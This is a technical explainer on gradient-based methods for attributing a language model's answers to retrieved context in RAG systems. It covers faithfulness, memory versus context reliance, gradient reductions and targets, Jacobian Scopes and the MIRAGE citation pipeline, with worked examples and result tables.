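# Gradient-based attribution of language model answers to retrieved context

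## What it means for a retrieved passage to drive an answer

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate which parts of a neural network's input influenced its output. When a language model answers a question from documents, these methods give each word in the documents a score, and high scores should mark the words the answer depended on. They compute the scores with back-propagation, the procedure also used to train the network. Much of the interest in these scores comes from citations, because someone who gets a medical or legal answer from a set of documents will want to know which document it came from.

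### How a model answers from retrieved passages

Language models usually answer questions from documents using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, which combined "parametric" memory, the facts a network absorbs into its weights during training, with "non-parametric" memory, text outside the network that a search step can retrieve. The paper listed provenance, or showing where an output came from, among the open research problems.

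*Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (Asai, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the common form of RAG, in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for text relevant to the user's question. The system joins that text and the question into a single prompt, and the language model continues the prompt. The retrieved text in the prompt is the retrieved context, which consists of passages. A passage can be a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document, depending on the unit being scored.

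A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It replaces each token with a vector of numbers, called the token's embedding, and computes only with vectors from then on. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps for the transformer, the standard architecture. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a weight for every position up to and including the current one, then adds up transformed copies of the vectors at those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Another block in the layer transforms the vector at each position separately.

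The attention weights are positive and sum to one because the head computes them with the softmax function, which turns any list of numbers z₁, …, zₙ into proportions:

softmax(zᵢ) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The model applies softmax again at the end to convert its raw scores, one per vocabulary entry, into probabilities for the next token. The whole computation from embeddings to probabilities is called a forward pass, and its intermediate values are called activations.

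The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. So every token of a finished answer has a probability given everything before it, and the probability of the whole answer is the product. For an answer R with tokens r₁, …, rₙ, a context C and a query Q:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

The product of token probabilities shrinks quickly as an answer gets longer. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give about 0.00003, so researchers usually work with the natural logarithm, here about −10.5. The target score is the number whose dependence on the context we want to explain. A common choice is the log-probability of the answer, or of one statement in it.

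The formula also shows that a passage can raise the probability of a late token either directly or by influencing an early token that then makes the late one likely. For example, once the model has written "Berlin", much of the rest of the sentence may follow from that word alone.

### Support and cause

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a context attribution method as one that takes the passages s₁, …, s_d and returns d scores, each meant to express how important that passage was to generating the answer. To score a single statement rather than the whole answer, the method uses the probability of that statement's tokens given the context, the query and the preceding part of the answer.

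The definition doesn't specify what "important" means, and the word has two different readings. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates them. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that support a statement, and the same sources would corroborate it if another model had written it. Contributive attribution looks for sources that caused the model to produce the statement. Worledge and colleagues defined it for training data, comparing the model with one trained without the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied the idea to the prompt, where the comparison takes far less compute because one can remove the passage and run the same model again.

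Suppose a user asks for the diameter of the Moon, and one passage gives its radius as 1,737 kilometres. The model confuses the two and gives 1,737 kilometres as the diameter. A search for passages that support this answer will find none. But the passage about the radius produced the answer, and a reader directed to it will find the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use misreadings of this kind to argue that contributive attribution is useful in its own right.

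A passage drives an answer to the extent that changing the passage would change the target score. The result can depend on whether the passage is removed, masked, altered in one fact, or changed very slightly. If two passages both state the fact in question, deleting either one may leave the answer as likely as before, while deleting both makes it improbable. Scoring each passage by deleting it alone would then make both appear unimportant.

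An attribution's faithfulness is how well it captures cause in this sense. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the standard account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its output.

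Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Agreement with evidence marked by human annotators therefore measures plausibility. They also think strict faithfulness is unattainable, because any explanation simplifies and some input will always expose the simplification, so they ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

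"Faithful" has a narrower meaning when applied to citations. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful only if the cited document is in the retrieved context, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. The Moon passage does not meet this definition because it does not support the statement, but an attribution that gave it a high score would still be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

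### When memory and passage agree

The distinction is hardest to apply when the model can answer without the passage. Wallat and colleagues use the example question "What is the capital of Germany?" If a retrieved passage states that the capital is Berlin, the model may take the answer from the passage and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so the text alone cannot show which occurred.

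Cohen-Wang and colleagues hold that when a statement comes from training rather than from the context, a contributive method should attribute it to no passage. But a statement can draw on both. Even if the model learned the answer in training, it still processes the passage, which might raise the probability of "Berlin" from 0.97 to 0.99. The memorized fact acts like another copy of the fact in the passage, except that no edit to the prompt can remove it.

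Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, gave the problem that name and looked for traces of it inside the model. They could not observe whether a model had relied on memory, so they used whether the passage had probably been in its training data as a proxy. For each of nine variants of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, they took 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. They counted the half from before March 2017 as seen in training and the half from after February 2018 as unseen. They ran the model with and without the passage, compared the activations at the last token, and reduced the difference in each selected layer to one number. They then tested whether a simple classifier could use these numbers to tell seen passages from unseen ones.

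The classifier reached an AUC between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen seen passage above a randomly chosen unseen one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Standard tests that use only the probability of the passage's own text scored 0.55 to 0.60 at best. Adding features from the generated text and the output probabilities to the internal features improved the classifier very little. Yu and colleagues conclude that the difference between the two conditions exists inside the model and hardly shows in its output.

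This result calls for caution. Llama 3.1's training data may well have included many of the "unseen" passages, since its standard prompt gives December 2023 as its knowledge cutoff. The two groups of passages also differ in age, and a classifier could partly be detecting that. Matching the groups by topic changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in the three models tested, which is evidence against topic as the explanation but leaves the age gap. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the signal fell to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a confound between membership and corpus of origin, but a confound would ordinarily make two groups easier to tell apart.

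Yu and colleagues state that their method cannot verify which source the model used for any individual answer. A model that saw a passage in training may recall the fact or read it from the prompt. A passage it never saw may still resemble training text closely enough to trigger recall. The absence of a signal does not show that the model relied on its context either, since it might use memory in a way the method does not detect. They say that verified attribution would need experiments in which the true source is known.

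One way to get such labels is to make the passages contradict the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a number, such as a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and their titles, and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the context if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify.

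These rates depend on how far the edit departs from the truth. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The same model could produce the correct value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it still followed the edited passage in 191 of them. The fact that a model has memorised something is therefore weak evidence that it answered from memory, which is a problem for any method that uses training exposure as a proxy for reliance on memory.

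The swap is also limited because it tests the model when the passage conflicts with its memory, whereas the two agreed in the original prompt. As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model might use a passage and still give the same answer after the passage is edited.

### Other ways to trace an answer

Gradient attribution leaves the prompt and answer unchanged and computes how the target score would respond to a very small change in each context token's embedding. Four other families of methods are in use, and each measures something somewhat different.

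**Asking the model to cite.** The prompt can instruct the model to put a numbered marker after each claim. The marker shows which passage the model names as its source, but the choice of marker may not depend on the computation that produced the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) traced the markers inside one Llama model and found that they rely heavily on shortcuts, such as a match between a name in the question and a name in the document. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) describe a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. When they appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead.

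A second model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another, can check whether the passage entails the answer sentence. This tests whether the passage could support the claim. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) object in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that entailment does not imply influence, because the answering model may have ignored a relevant passage and relied on memory. The check is still useful to a reader who only wants to know whether the claim is well supported.

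One way to measure a passage's influence is to delete it, keep the answer fixed and recompute the answer's probability. The drop measures how much less likely the answer is without the passage, which is close to the definition of cause given above. But if two passages contain the same information, deleting either one may barely change the probability. Testing every combination of passages would deal with this redundancy, but twenty passages have more than a million subsets. ContextCite instead samples random subsets, fits a linear model to the resulting probabilities and uses the fitted weights as scores. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

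The forward pass already computes attention weights, so using them for attribution takes almost no extra compute. They measure how strongly each head drew on each position, but not how much that affected the output, partly because a large weight on a small vector moves little information, as Ferrando and colleagues point out. Heads also serve different functions, and a plain average of their weights works for some models but fails badly for others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) therefore uses removal experiments to learn a separate coefficient for each head. The weights can then be used to predict the effect of removing a passage, with little compute.

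## The gradient of an answer token at the context embeddings

Scoring every word of a context by deletion takes one forward pass per word. Gradient attribution instead measures the effect of very small changes to the embeddings, and a single backward pass computes this for every word.

### From a finished answer to a gradient vector

Differentiation needs quantities that can change by small amounts. Words can't, since the vocabulary has nothing halfway between "Bonn" and "Berlin", but embeddings are lists of real numbers and can. Picking the next token is also all-or-nothing: a slight shift in the context either leaves the pick alone or replaces it with a different token. The procedure therefore keeps the answer that the model has already generated and differentiates its probability. It has five steps:

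1. Join the prompt and the answer into one sequence and look up the embedding of each token. Each embedding is a vector of d numbers, and xᵢ stands for that of context token i.
2. Run one forward pass over the sequence. Each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, so this pass gives the probability of every answer token given everything before it.
3. Compute one number from these outputs, the target score F. It could be the log-probability of the whole answer, of one sentence, or of one token.
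4. Run a backward pass from F to the embeddings. The model's weights stay as they are, whereas training would go on to adjust them.
5. Read off the gradient at each context token, gᵢ = ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is also a vector of d numbers.

Each entry of gᵢ is the rate at which F changes with one coordinate of the embedding while everything else stays constant. Adding a small vector δ to xᵢ changes the target score by about

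F(xᵢ + δ) − F(xᵢ) ≈ gᵢ · δ

where the dot product gᵢ · δ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes the gradient in the same way, as the linear part of a Taylor expansion and therefore as the model's sensitivity to each input dimension. The approximation is only good for small δ, and deleting a word is not a small change.

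Because the answer is held fixed, the gradient of a later token treats the earlier answer tokens as given. If a passage led the model to write "Berlin" and later words follow from "Berlin", the gradients of those later words leave out that influence. It appears only in the gradient for "Berlin" itself, so a target score includes it when it covers the whole answer but not when it covers only the last few words.

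The answer tokens are also inputs, so the backward pass produces gradients at their embeddings too. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The generated words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir", but someone asking which part of the prompt "noir" came from is looking for "black". Nguyen used integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over a series of altered inputs, to measure how much attribution the generated words can receive. For 120 short questions, the model's own answer tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Most of the rest went to the formatting tokens of the chat template. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to read such a result as evidence that the prompt hardly mattered.

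Nguyen then held the answer tokens fixed, so that only prompt tokens could receive attribution. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the two versions. The ranking changed because the method averages gradients over altered inputs, and holding some tokens fixed changes those inputs. A plain gradient at a context token already treats all other embeddings as constant, so ignoring the gradients at the answer tokens does not change the ranking of the context tokens.

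### Why one backward pass covers every token

Back-propagation is an application of the chain rule. If F depends on b, and b depends on a, then the rate at which F changes with a is the rate at which F changes with b times the rate at which b changes with a. If a affects F along several routes, the rates for each route are added. A context token can affect an answer token along very many routes, because attention heads in each layer copy information to later positions, and heads in the next layer copy it again from there.

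The backward pass sums the contributions of all these routes without listing them. It starts at F, whose derivative with respect to itself is 1, and goes through the operations of the forward pass in reverse order. When it reaches an intermediate value, it already has the derivative of F with respect to each result that the model computed directly from that value. It multiplies each of these derivatives by the derivative of that result with respect to the value, then adds the products to get the derivative of F with respect to the value. All routes through the value share this derivative, which keeps the computation manageable. The pass ends with a gradient for every embedding.

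A context of 10,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each has about 41 million inputs, so nudging them one at a time would take about 41 million forward passes. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that applying the chain rule from the inputs towards the output also takes one pass per input, while applying it backwards from a single output takes one pass in total. For the backward method, *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018) gives an upper bound of four times the operations of the function itself, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a usual figure of four to five times. The backward pass also needs memory to store the activations from the forward pass.

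All this depends on F being a single number. A function with several outputs has a matrix of derivatives, called the Jacobian, with one row per output. Each backward pass produces one row, so scoring the context separately for each token of a 200-token answer takes 200 backward passes.

One backward pass can also compute the gradient of a weighted sum of the outputs, as long as the weights are constants. *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) calls the result a vector-Jacobian product and notes that it doesn't require computing the Jacobian. The log-probability of a whole answer is such a sum, with one term per token, so one pass is enough. But the terms' gradients can cancel. If shifting an embedding in some direction makes one answer token more likely and another less likely to the same degree, the gradient of the sum is zero in that direction, even though the context token affects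 both.

Computing a gradient at every generation step avoids the cancellation. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) take the gradient of each next token's raw score, but with respect to the outputs of the attention heads instead of the embeddings. They also point out that noise can accumulate across the steps.

### Turning a vector into one score

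A vector of 4,096 numbers is not yet a score, and its separate coordinates mean nothing to a reader. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for attributing generated text, describes the step that reduces them to one number as "fundamental but often overlooked". For a token with embedding x and gradient g, the usual choices are:

L1 norm: |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|

L2 norm: √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

Gradient times input: g · x = g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_d x_d

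*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the largest change in F from moving the embedding by a small distance ε is ε times the gradient's L2 norm. If each coordinate can instead move by up to ε independently, the largest change is ε times the L1 norm. In either case, the direction that produces the largest change need not lead towards the embedding of any real word.

Norms are never negative, so a passage that made the answer more likely can get the same score as one that made it less likely. This is a problem for someone who wants to know where an answer came from, because retrieved passages often disagree.

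Gradient times input gives each token a signed score, g · x. Setting δ = −x in the linear approximation shows that replacing the embedding with zeros would change F by about −g · x, so a positive score means that the token's embedding raises F compared with a vector of zeros. But zero is an arbitrary baseline, since it isn't the embedding of a blank or neutral word. The terms of the dot product can also cancel, so the score is zero when g and x are at right angles, however long g is.

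Some papers average the gradient's entries, which also gives a signed score. This average reflects the effect of adding the same small amount to every coordinate of the embedding, and there is no reason why that direction should mean anything.

Papers use these names inconsistently. In *GlobEnc* (2022) and in Liu and colleagues' experiments, "gradient × input" means the L2 norm of the entry-by-entry product of g and x, which has no sign. A comparison that includes "gradient × input" may therefore have tested either the signed or the unsigned version, and readers have to check the formula.

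### A worked example with three tokens

A single attention head with three tokens is small enough to calculate by hand. The head assigns each token an attention logit aᵢ, turns the logits into weights wᵢ with softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' values vᵢ:

z = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Let the logits be (2, 0, 0) and the values (2, 0, −1). The weights are then about 0.787, 0.107 and 0.107, and z is about 1.47. For simplicity, the example treats the pair (aᵢ, vᵢ) as the token's embedding and z as the target score. A real model uses learned matrices to compute the logit and the value from a much longer embedding.

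The derivatives are

∂z/∂vᵢ = wᵢ

∂z/∂aᵢ = wᵢ(vᵢ − z)

The formula for the logit adds up the effects of the changes in each token's weight. Raising the first token's logit increases its own weight, which contributes 0.335. It also lowers the other two weights. Lowering the second contributes nothing because that token's value is 0, and lowering the third contributes 0.084 because that token's value is negative. The total is 0.419, which equals 0.787 × (2 − 1.467).

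| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding (logit, value) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Gradient | (0.42, 0.79) | (−0.16, 0.11) | (−0.26, 0.11) |
| L1 norm | 1.21 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| L2 norm | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 2.41 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Change in z when the token is deleted | −1.97 | +0.17 | +0.29 |

Every measure ranks token 1 first by a wide margin. The norms also rank tokens 2 and 3 in the same order as deletion, but they don't show that both tokens lower z. Gradient times input has the right sign for token 3, whose deletion raises z.

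Token 2 scores exactly zero on gradient times input because its embedding is (0, 0), yet deleting it raises z by 0.17. The token adds nothing to the weighted sum, but it receives about a tenth of the attention, and most of that goes to token 1 when token 2 is deleted. Replacing the embedding with zeros would change nothing, while deletion also removes the token from the softmax. An irrelevant passage in a retrieved context can likewise draw attention away from a relevant one, so a score of zero doesn't establish that a token had no effect.

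The linear approximation overestimates the effect of replacing token 1's embedding with zeros. The token's score of 2.41 is the predicted drop in z, but z would fall by only 1.80, from 1.47 to −0.33. The two differ because the slope changes as the embedding moves toward zero and the token loses attention.

The formulas above are a special case of a theorem in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* by Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024). They derived the exact gradient at each token's embedding for a classifier with one layer of attention heads. For each head, the gradient is the token's attention weight times the sum of two terms, one that depends on how the final layer uses the token's value and one that depends on how far that value is from the weighted average of all the values, like vᵢ − z in the example. Because the attention weight multiplies both terms, gradients partly agree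 with attention weights in such a shallow model, but a token with a large attention weight can still have a negative effect. They warn that the relationship may not carry over to deeper models.

The choice of reduction can make a large difference. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) trained text classifiers on data containing inserted artificial tokens that determined the correct label. These classifiers got almost every example with inserted tokens right, while classifiers trained without such examples did no better than chance on them, so the correct predictions had to depend on the inserted tokens. Bastings and colleagues then measured what share of these tokens each method ranked at the top.

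For BERT, a transformer from 2018, both norms found 87% to 100% of the inserted tokens, depending on the dataset and the pattern. Signed gradient times input found 29% to 59%, and the plain average found 34% to 46%. For an LSTM, an older network without attention layers, gradient times input usually outperformed the norms. It found every inserted token when a single token determined the label, but only 35% to 92% when two were needed.

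The experiment shows that a reduction that works on one architecture can fail on another. It doesn't show which reduction suits a model that writes answers, because the models tested were classifiers with two possible labels. The test also didn't penalise reductions that discard the sign, because the inserted tokens always favoured the label.

Researchers still use both kinds of reduction. *ABLE* (2026), which compares models by their attributions, uses signed gradient times input, with the summed log-probability of a multiple-choice option as the target. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the L1 norm for retrieved contexts, with the probability of the whole answer as the target, and describes the gradients as very noisy. *GBC* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how strongly one AI agent's output depends on another's, and offers both the L1 norm and gradient times input.

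### Probability, log-probability or logit

As these examples show, some methods differentiate the probability of the answer and others its logarithm. For a single backward pass this makes less difference than one might expect, because

∇log p = ∇p / p

where ∇ stands for the gradient at a context token. The probability p is the same for all context tokens, so switching from one target to the other multiplies every score by the same positive number. The ranking doesn't change, whether the reduction is a norm or gradient times input, and this also holds for the probability of a whole answer.

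The logarithm is still the better choice for long answers. The product of a thousand token probabilities can be so small that it rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, and if a program differentiates the product directly, the gradient can round to zero too.

The logit is a different matter. It is the raw score ℓ that the model computes for a vocabulary entry before the final softmax. Differentiating the log-probability of an answer token y gives

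∇log p_y = ∇ℓ_y − Σⱼ pⱼ ∇ℓⱼ

so the log-probability takes the gradient of the token's own logit and subtracts the average over all vocabulary entries, weighted by their probabilities. If a context token raises every logit equally, no probability changes, but the token would get a high score with the logit as target. A context token can also make the answer more likely by lowering the logits of its competitors, and the logit target misses this. The log-probability is therefore closer to the question of what drove the answer. Contrastive targets, which *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced for language models, compare the answer token with one chosen alternative instead.

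Nguyen measured how far the three targets disagree, again using integrated gradients and the same 120 questions. The rank correlation between the prompt tokens' scores was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability. With plain gradients of a single answer token, the correlation between log-probability and probability would be exactly 1, because the gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, which is the same number for every prompt token. Integrated gradients can reorder the tokens because they average gradients over several altered inputs, and p differs from one input to the next. Logit and log-probability can also disagree with plain gradients, but these figures don't show by how much.

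Bastings and colleagues found that switching between logit and probability made little difference to plain gradients. This is expected mathematically because their classifiers computed the probability from a single logit, with no competing logits to subtract.

How confident the model is also affects the size of the gradient. The table gives the derivative of each target with respect to the answer token's own logit, for three levels of confidence:

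| Target | Derivative | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Logit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the shrinking factor 1 − p and recommends log-odds to correct for it. The paper is about tracing predictions to training examples with gradients at the model's weights, but the factor arises in the final softmax, so it affects gradients at the embeddings in the same way. If the logits themselves barely respond to the context, the gradient at the embeddings will be small with any of these targets, including log-odds.

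For one answer token, the factor 1 − p again does not change the ranking, but it matters when the target score sums over the tokens of an answer. If the model opens the sentence with a word that had a probability of 0.5 and copies "Berlin" from a passage with a probability of 0.99, then, other things being equal, the opening word counts fifty times as much in the gradient of the summed log-probability, although a reader would care far more about "Berlin". Using log-odds would remove this imbalance, but it would also give full weight to tokens that were never in doubt, such as the second half of a word split into two tokens, so log-odds are not obviously the better default.

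### Targets that describe the whole prediction

The targets so far all require a particular token or answer. This can be too narrow when several continuations would be equally good, as in translation, where the token the model picked is one of many it might have used. *Jacobian Scopes* offers targets that describe the model's prediction as a whole.

The method starts from y, the vector at the last position from which the model computes its logits. The logits are Wy, where the matrix W has one row per vocabulary entry. For each context token there is a Jacobian J, which contains the derivatives of all entries of y with respect to all entries of the token's embedding. Computing J in full would take one backward pass per entry of y, which is thousands in a large model. Liu and colleagues instead choose one direction v and define the token's influence as

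influence = ‖vᵀJ‖₂

This is the L2 norm of the gradient of v · y, with v treated as a constant, and takes one backward pass for all the tokens. They propose three choices of v:

- **Semantic Scope** uses the row of W that belongs to the target token. Then v · y is that token's logit, and the score is the ordinary L2 gradient norm with the logit as target. In one example with a Llama model, the prediction that a person was "liberal" depended most on the word "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" on "the South".
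- **Fisher Scope** uses the direction in which a small change to y alters the predicted probabilities the most.
- **Temperature Scope** uses the direction of y itself, so that the target is the length of y. Making y longer without turning it multiplies all logits by the same factor, which concentrates the probability on the likeliest tokens. The score therefore reflects how much a context token affects the model's confidence.

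Fisher Scope needs some explanation, because the obvious approach fails. One would like to differentiate the distance between the original prediction and the prediction after a small change. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. Its slope at zero change is therefore zero, and every token would score nothing. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead. The curvature with respect to y is the Fisher information matrix,

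Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W

where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with these probabilities on its diagonal. The model's output already supplies everything in this formula, so it takes no further passes. Fisher Scope sets v to the matrix's leading eigenvector, the direction of greatest curvature. On average this direction accounted for only about 37% of the total curvature in 1,000 test passages, and the ten leading directions for about 65%. Yet including up to 256 directions, with one backward pass each, improved the results only slightly.

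Liu and colleagues ran a deletion test of the scores on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. IWSLT2017 provides German sentences with English translations, and the model must predict the last word of the translation. The researchers replaced the embeddings of the highest-scored 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct last word fell. The table combines the three levels into one figure, and a more negative figure means a larger fall. "Gradient × input" is the unsigned version.

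| Model and dataset | Random | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, LAMBADA | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IWSLT2017 | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LAMBADA | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
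| Qwen2.5 1.5B, LAMBADA | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IWSLT2017 | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, IWSLT2017 | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma 3 1B, LAMBADA | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma 3 1B, IWSLT2017 | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
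| Gemma 3 4B, LAMBADA | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B, IWSLT2017 | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

In each row, Liu and colleagues compared the best Scope with the better of the two established methods, passage by passage. The Scope was significantly better in 10 of the 12 rows. On IWSLT2017, the difference was inconclusive for Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients was clearly better for Gemma 3 4B. Picking the best of three Scopes on the same passages gives the Scopes some advantage, but it can't explain much of the result, since Fisher Scope alone has a better average than both established methods in 11 rows.

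The improvements are small, however. In the ten rows where the Scopes came out ahead, they gained 0.03 to 0.16, while even the plain gradient norm (Semantic Scope) beats random deletion by 0.6 to 1.5. The plain norm and unsigned gradient × input are about equally good, with each ahead in six rows. The test did not include signed gradient × input, which might have done better. Deleting a token that had counted against the correct word makes that word more likely, and an unsigned score doesn't distinguish such tokens from helpful ones.

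The results also depend on what replaces the deleted tokens. When Liu and colleagues repeated the test with the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 rows. For Gemma 3 4B on IWSLT2017, Temperature Scope went from the weakest of the five gradient methods to the strongest. The differences between methods on the Gemma models also became very small, so the Scopes' one clear defeat may be due as much to the zero vectors as to the Scopes themselves.

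Fisher and Temperature Scope do surprisingly well, given that neither uses the correct word and the test measures only that word's probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that the most likely words depend on the same context tokens that shift the whole prediction. This seems plausible when the correct word is among the likely ones. If the model's answer contains an improbable token, the context tokens that shift the prediction most may have little influence on it, and a target that uses that token would be safer.

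The extra targets add little computation. For one short translation prompt, the forward pass took 0.069 seconds and the backward pass 0.027 seconds, with gradients for the weights switched off. But the test covered only the last word of short texts, while attribution to retrieved context has to explain an answer of many tokens. Fisher Scope is awkward to extend to such answers because an eigenvector is only defined up to its sign. If the targets for several answer tokens were added together, they would reinforce or cancel each other arbitrarily, so the scores need a separate backward pass for each token.

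## From token scores to cited documents

Someone checking an answer wants to know which document supports each sentence. A gradient scores every context token, but only for one target, and a sentence contains many possible targets. Qi and colleagues built MIRAGE to turn gradient scores into document citations for RAG. It selects the answer tokens that need explaining, computes a gradient for each, and cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring context tokens.

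MIRAGE extends PECoRe, a framework for translation introduced in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023). Translators often need the preceding sentences, for instance to choose between the French "ils" (masculine) and "elles" (feminine) for English "they". In one example, a model writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?" when it sees the preceding sentences and "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" when it doesn't. PECoRe first searches the translation for words like "elles" that depend on the context, then searches the context for the words that influenced them. Qi and colleagues applied these two steps to retrieved documents and added the conversion into citations.

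### Finding the answer tokens that depend on the context

MIRAGE runs the model twice over the finished answer, once with the documents in the prompt and once without them. At each position in the answer, this gives two probability distributions over the vocabulary, P_ctx and P_no-ctx. The score of answer token i is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

mᵢ = Σᵥ P_ctx(v) × log(P_ctx(v) / P_no-ctx(v))

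The sum runs over all vocabulary entries v. The score grows as the two predictions move apart.

Both runs use the same earlier answer tokens. In the hotel example, the run without context is given "Sont-" as the start of the sentence, although on its own the model would have started with "Ils". The next position then compares "elles" with "ils", the choice that the context decided. As a side effect, words that follow from earlier parts of the answer get low scores, even if those parts came from a document.

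Qi and colleagues illustrate their method with an answer containing the word "smaller", where the model would have written "PC" without the documents. Suppose the probabilities are as follows (the numbers are invented, and "other" stands for the rest of the vocabulary, treated as one token):

| | smaller | PC | other |
|---|---|---|---|
| With documents | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Without documents | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

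The divergence is 0.6 × log 12 + 0.1 × log 0.2 + 0.3 × log 0.67, or about 1.21.

Whether 1.21 is high depends on the rest of the answer. MIRAGE calls a token context-sensitive if its score is at least one standard deviation above the mean of the answer's scores:

mᵢ ≥ mean(m) + sd(m)

If the answer has eight tokens with scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 1.21, 0.03, 0.04, 0.35 and 0.08, the mean is 0.24 and the standard deviation is 0.38. The threshold is their sum, 0.62, and only "smaller", with a score of 1.21, exceeds it.

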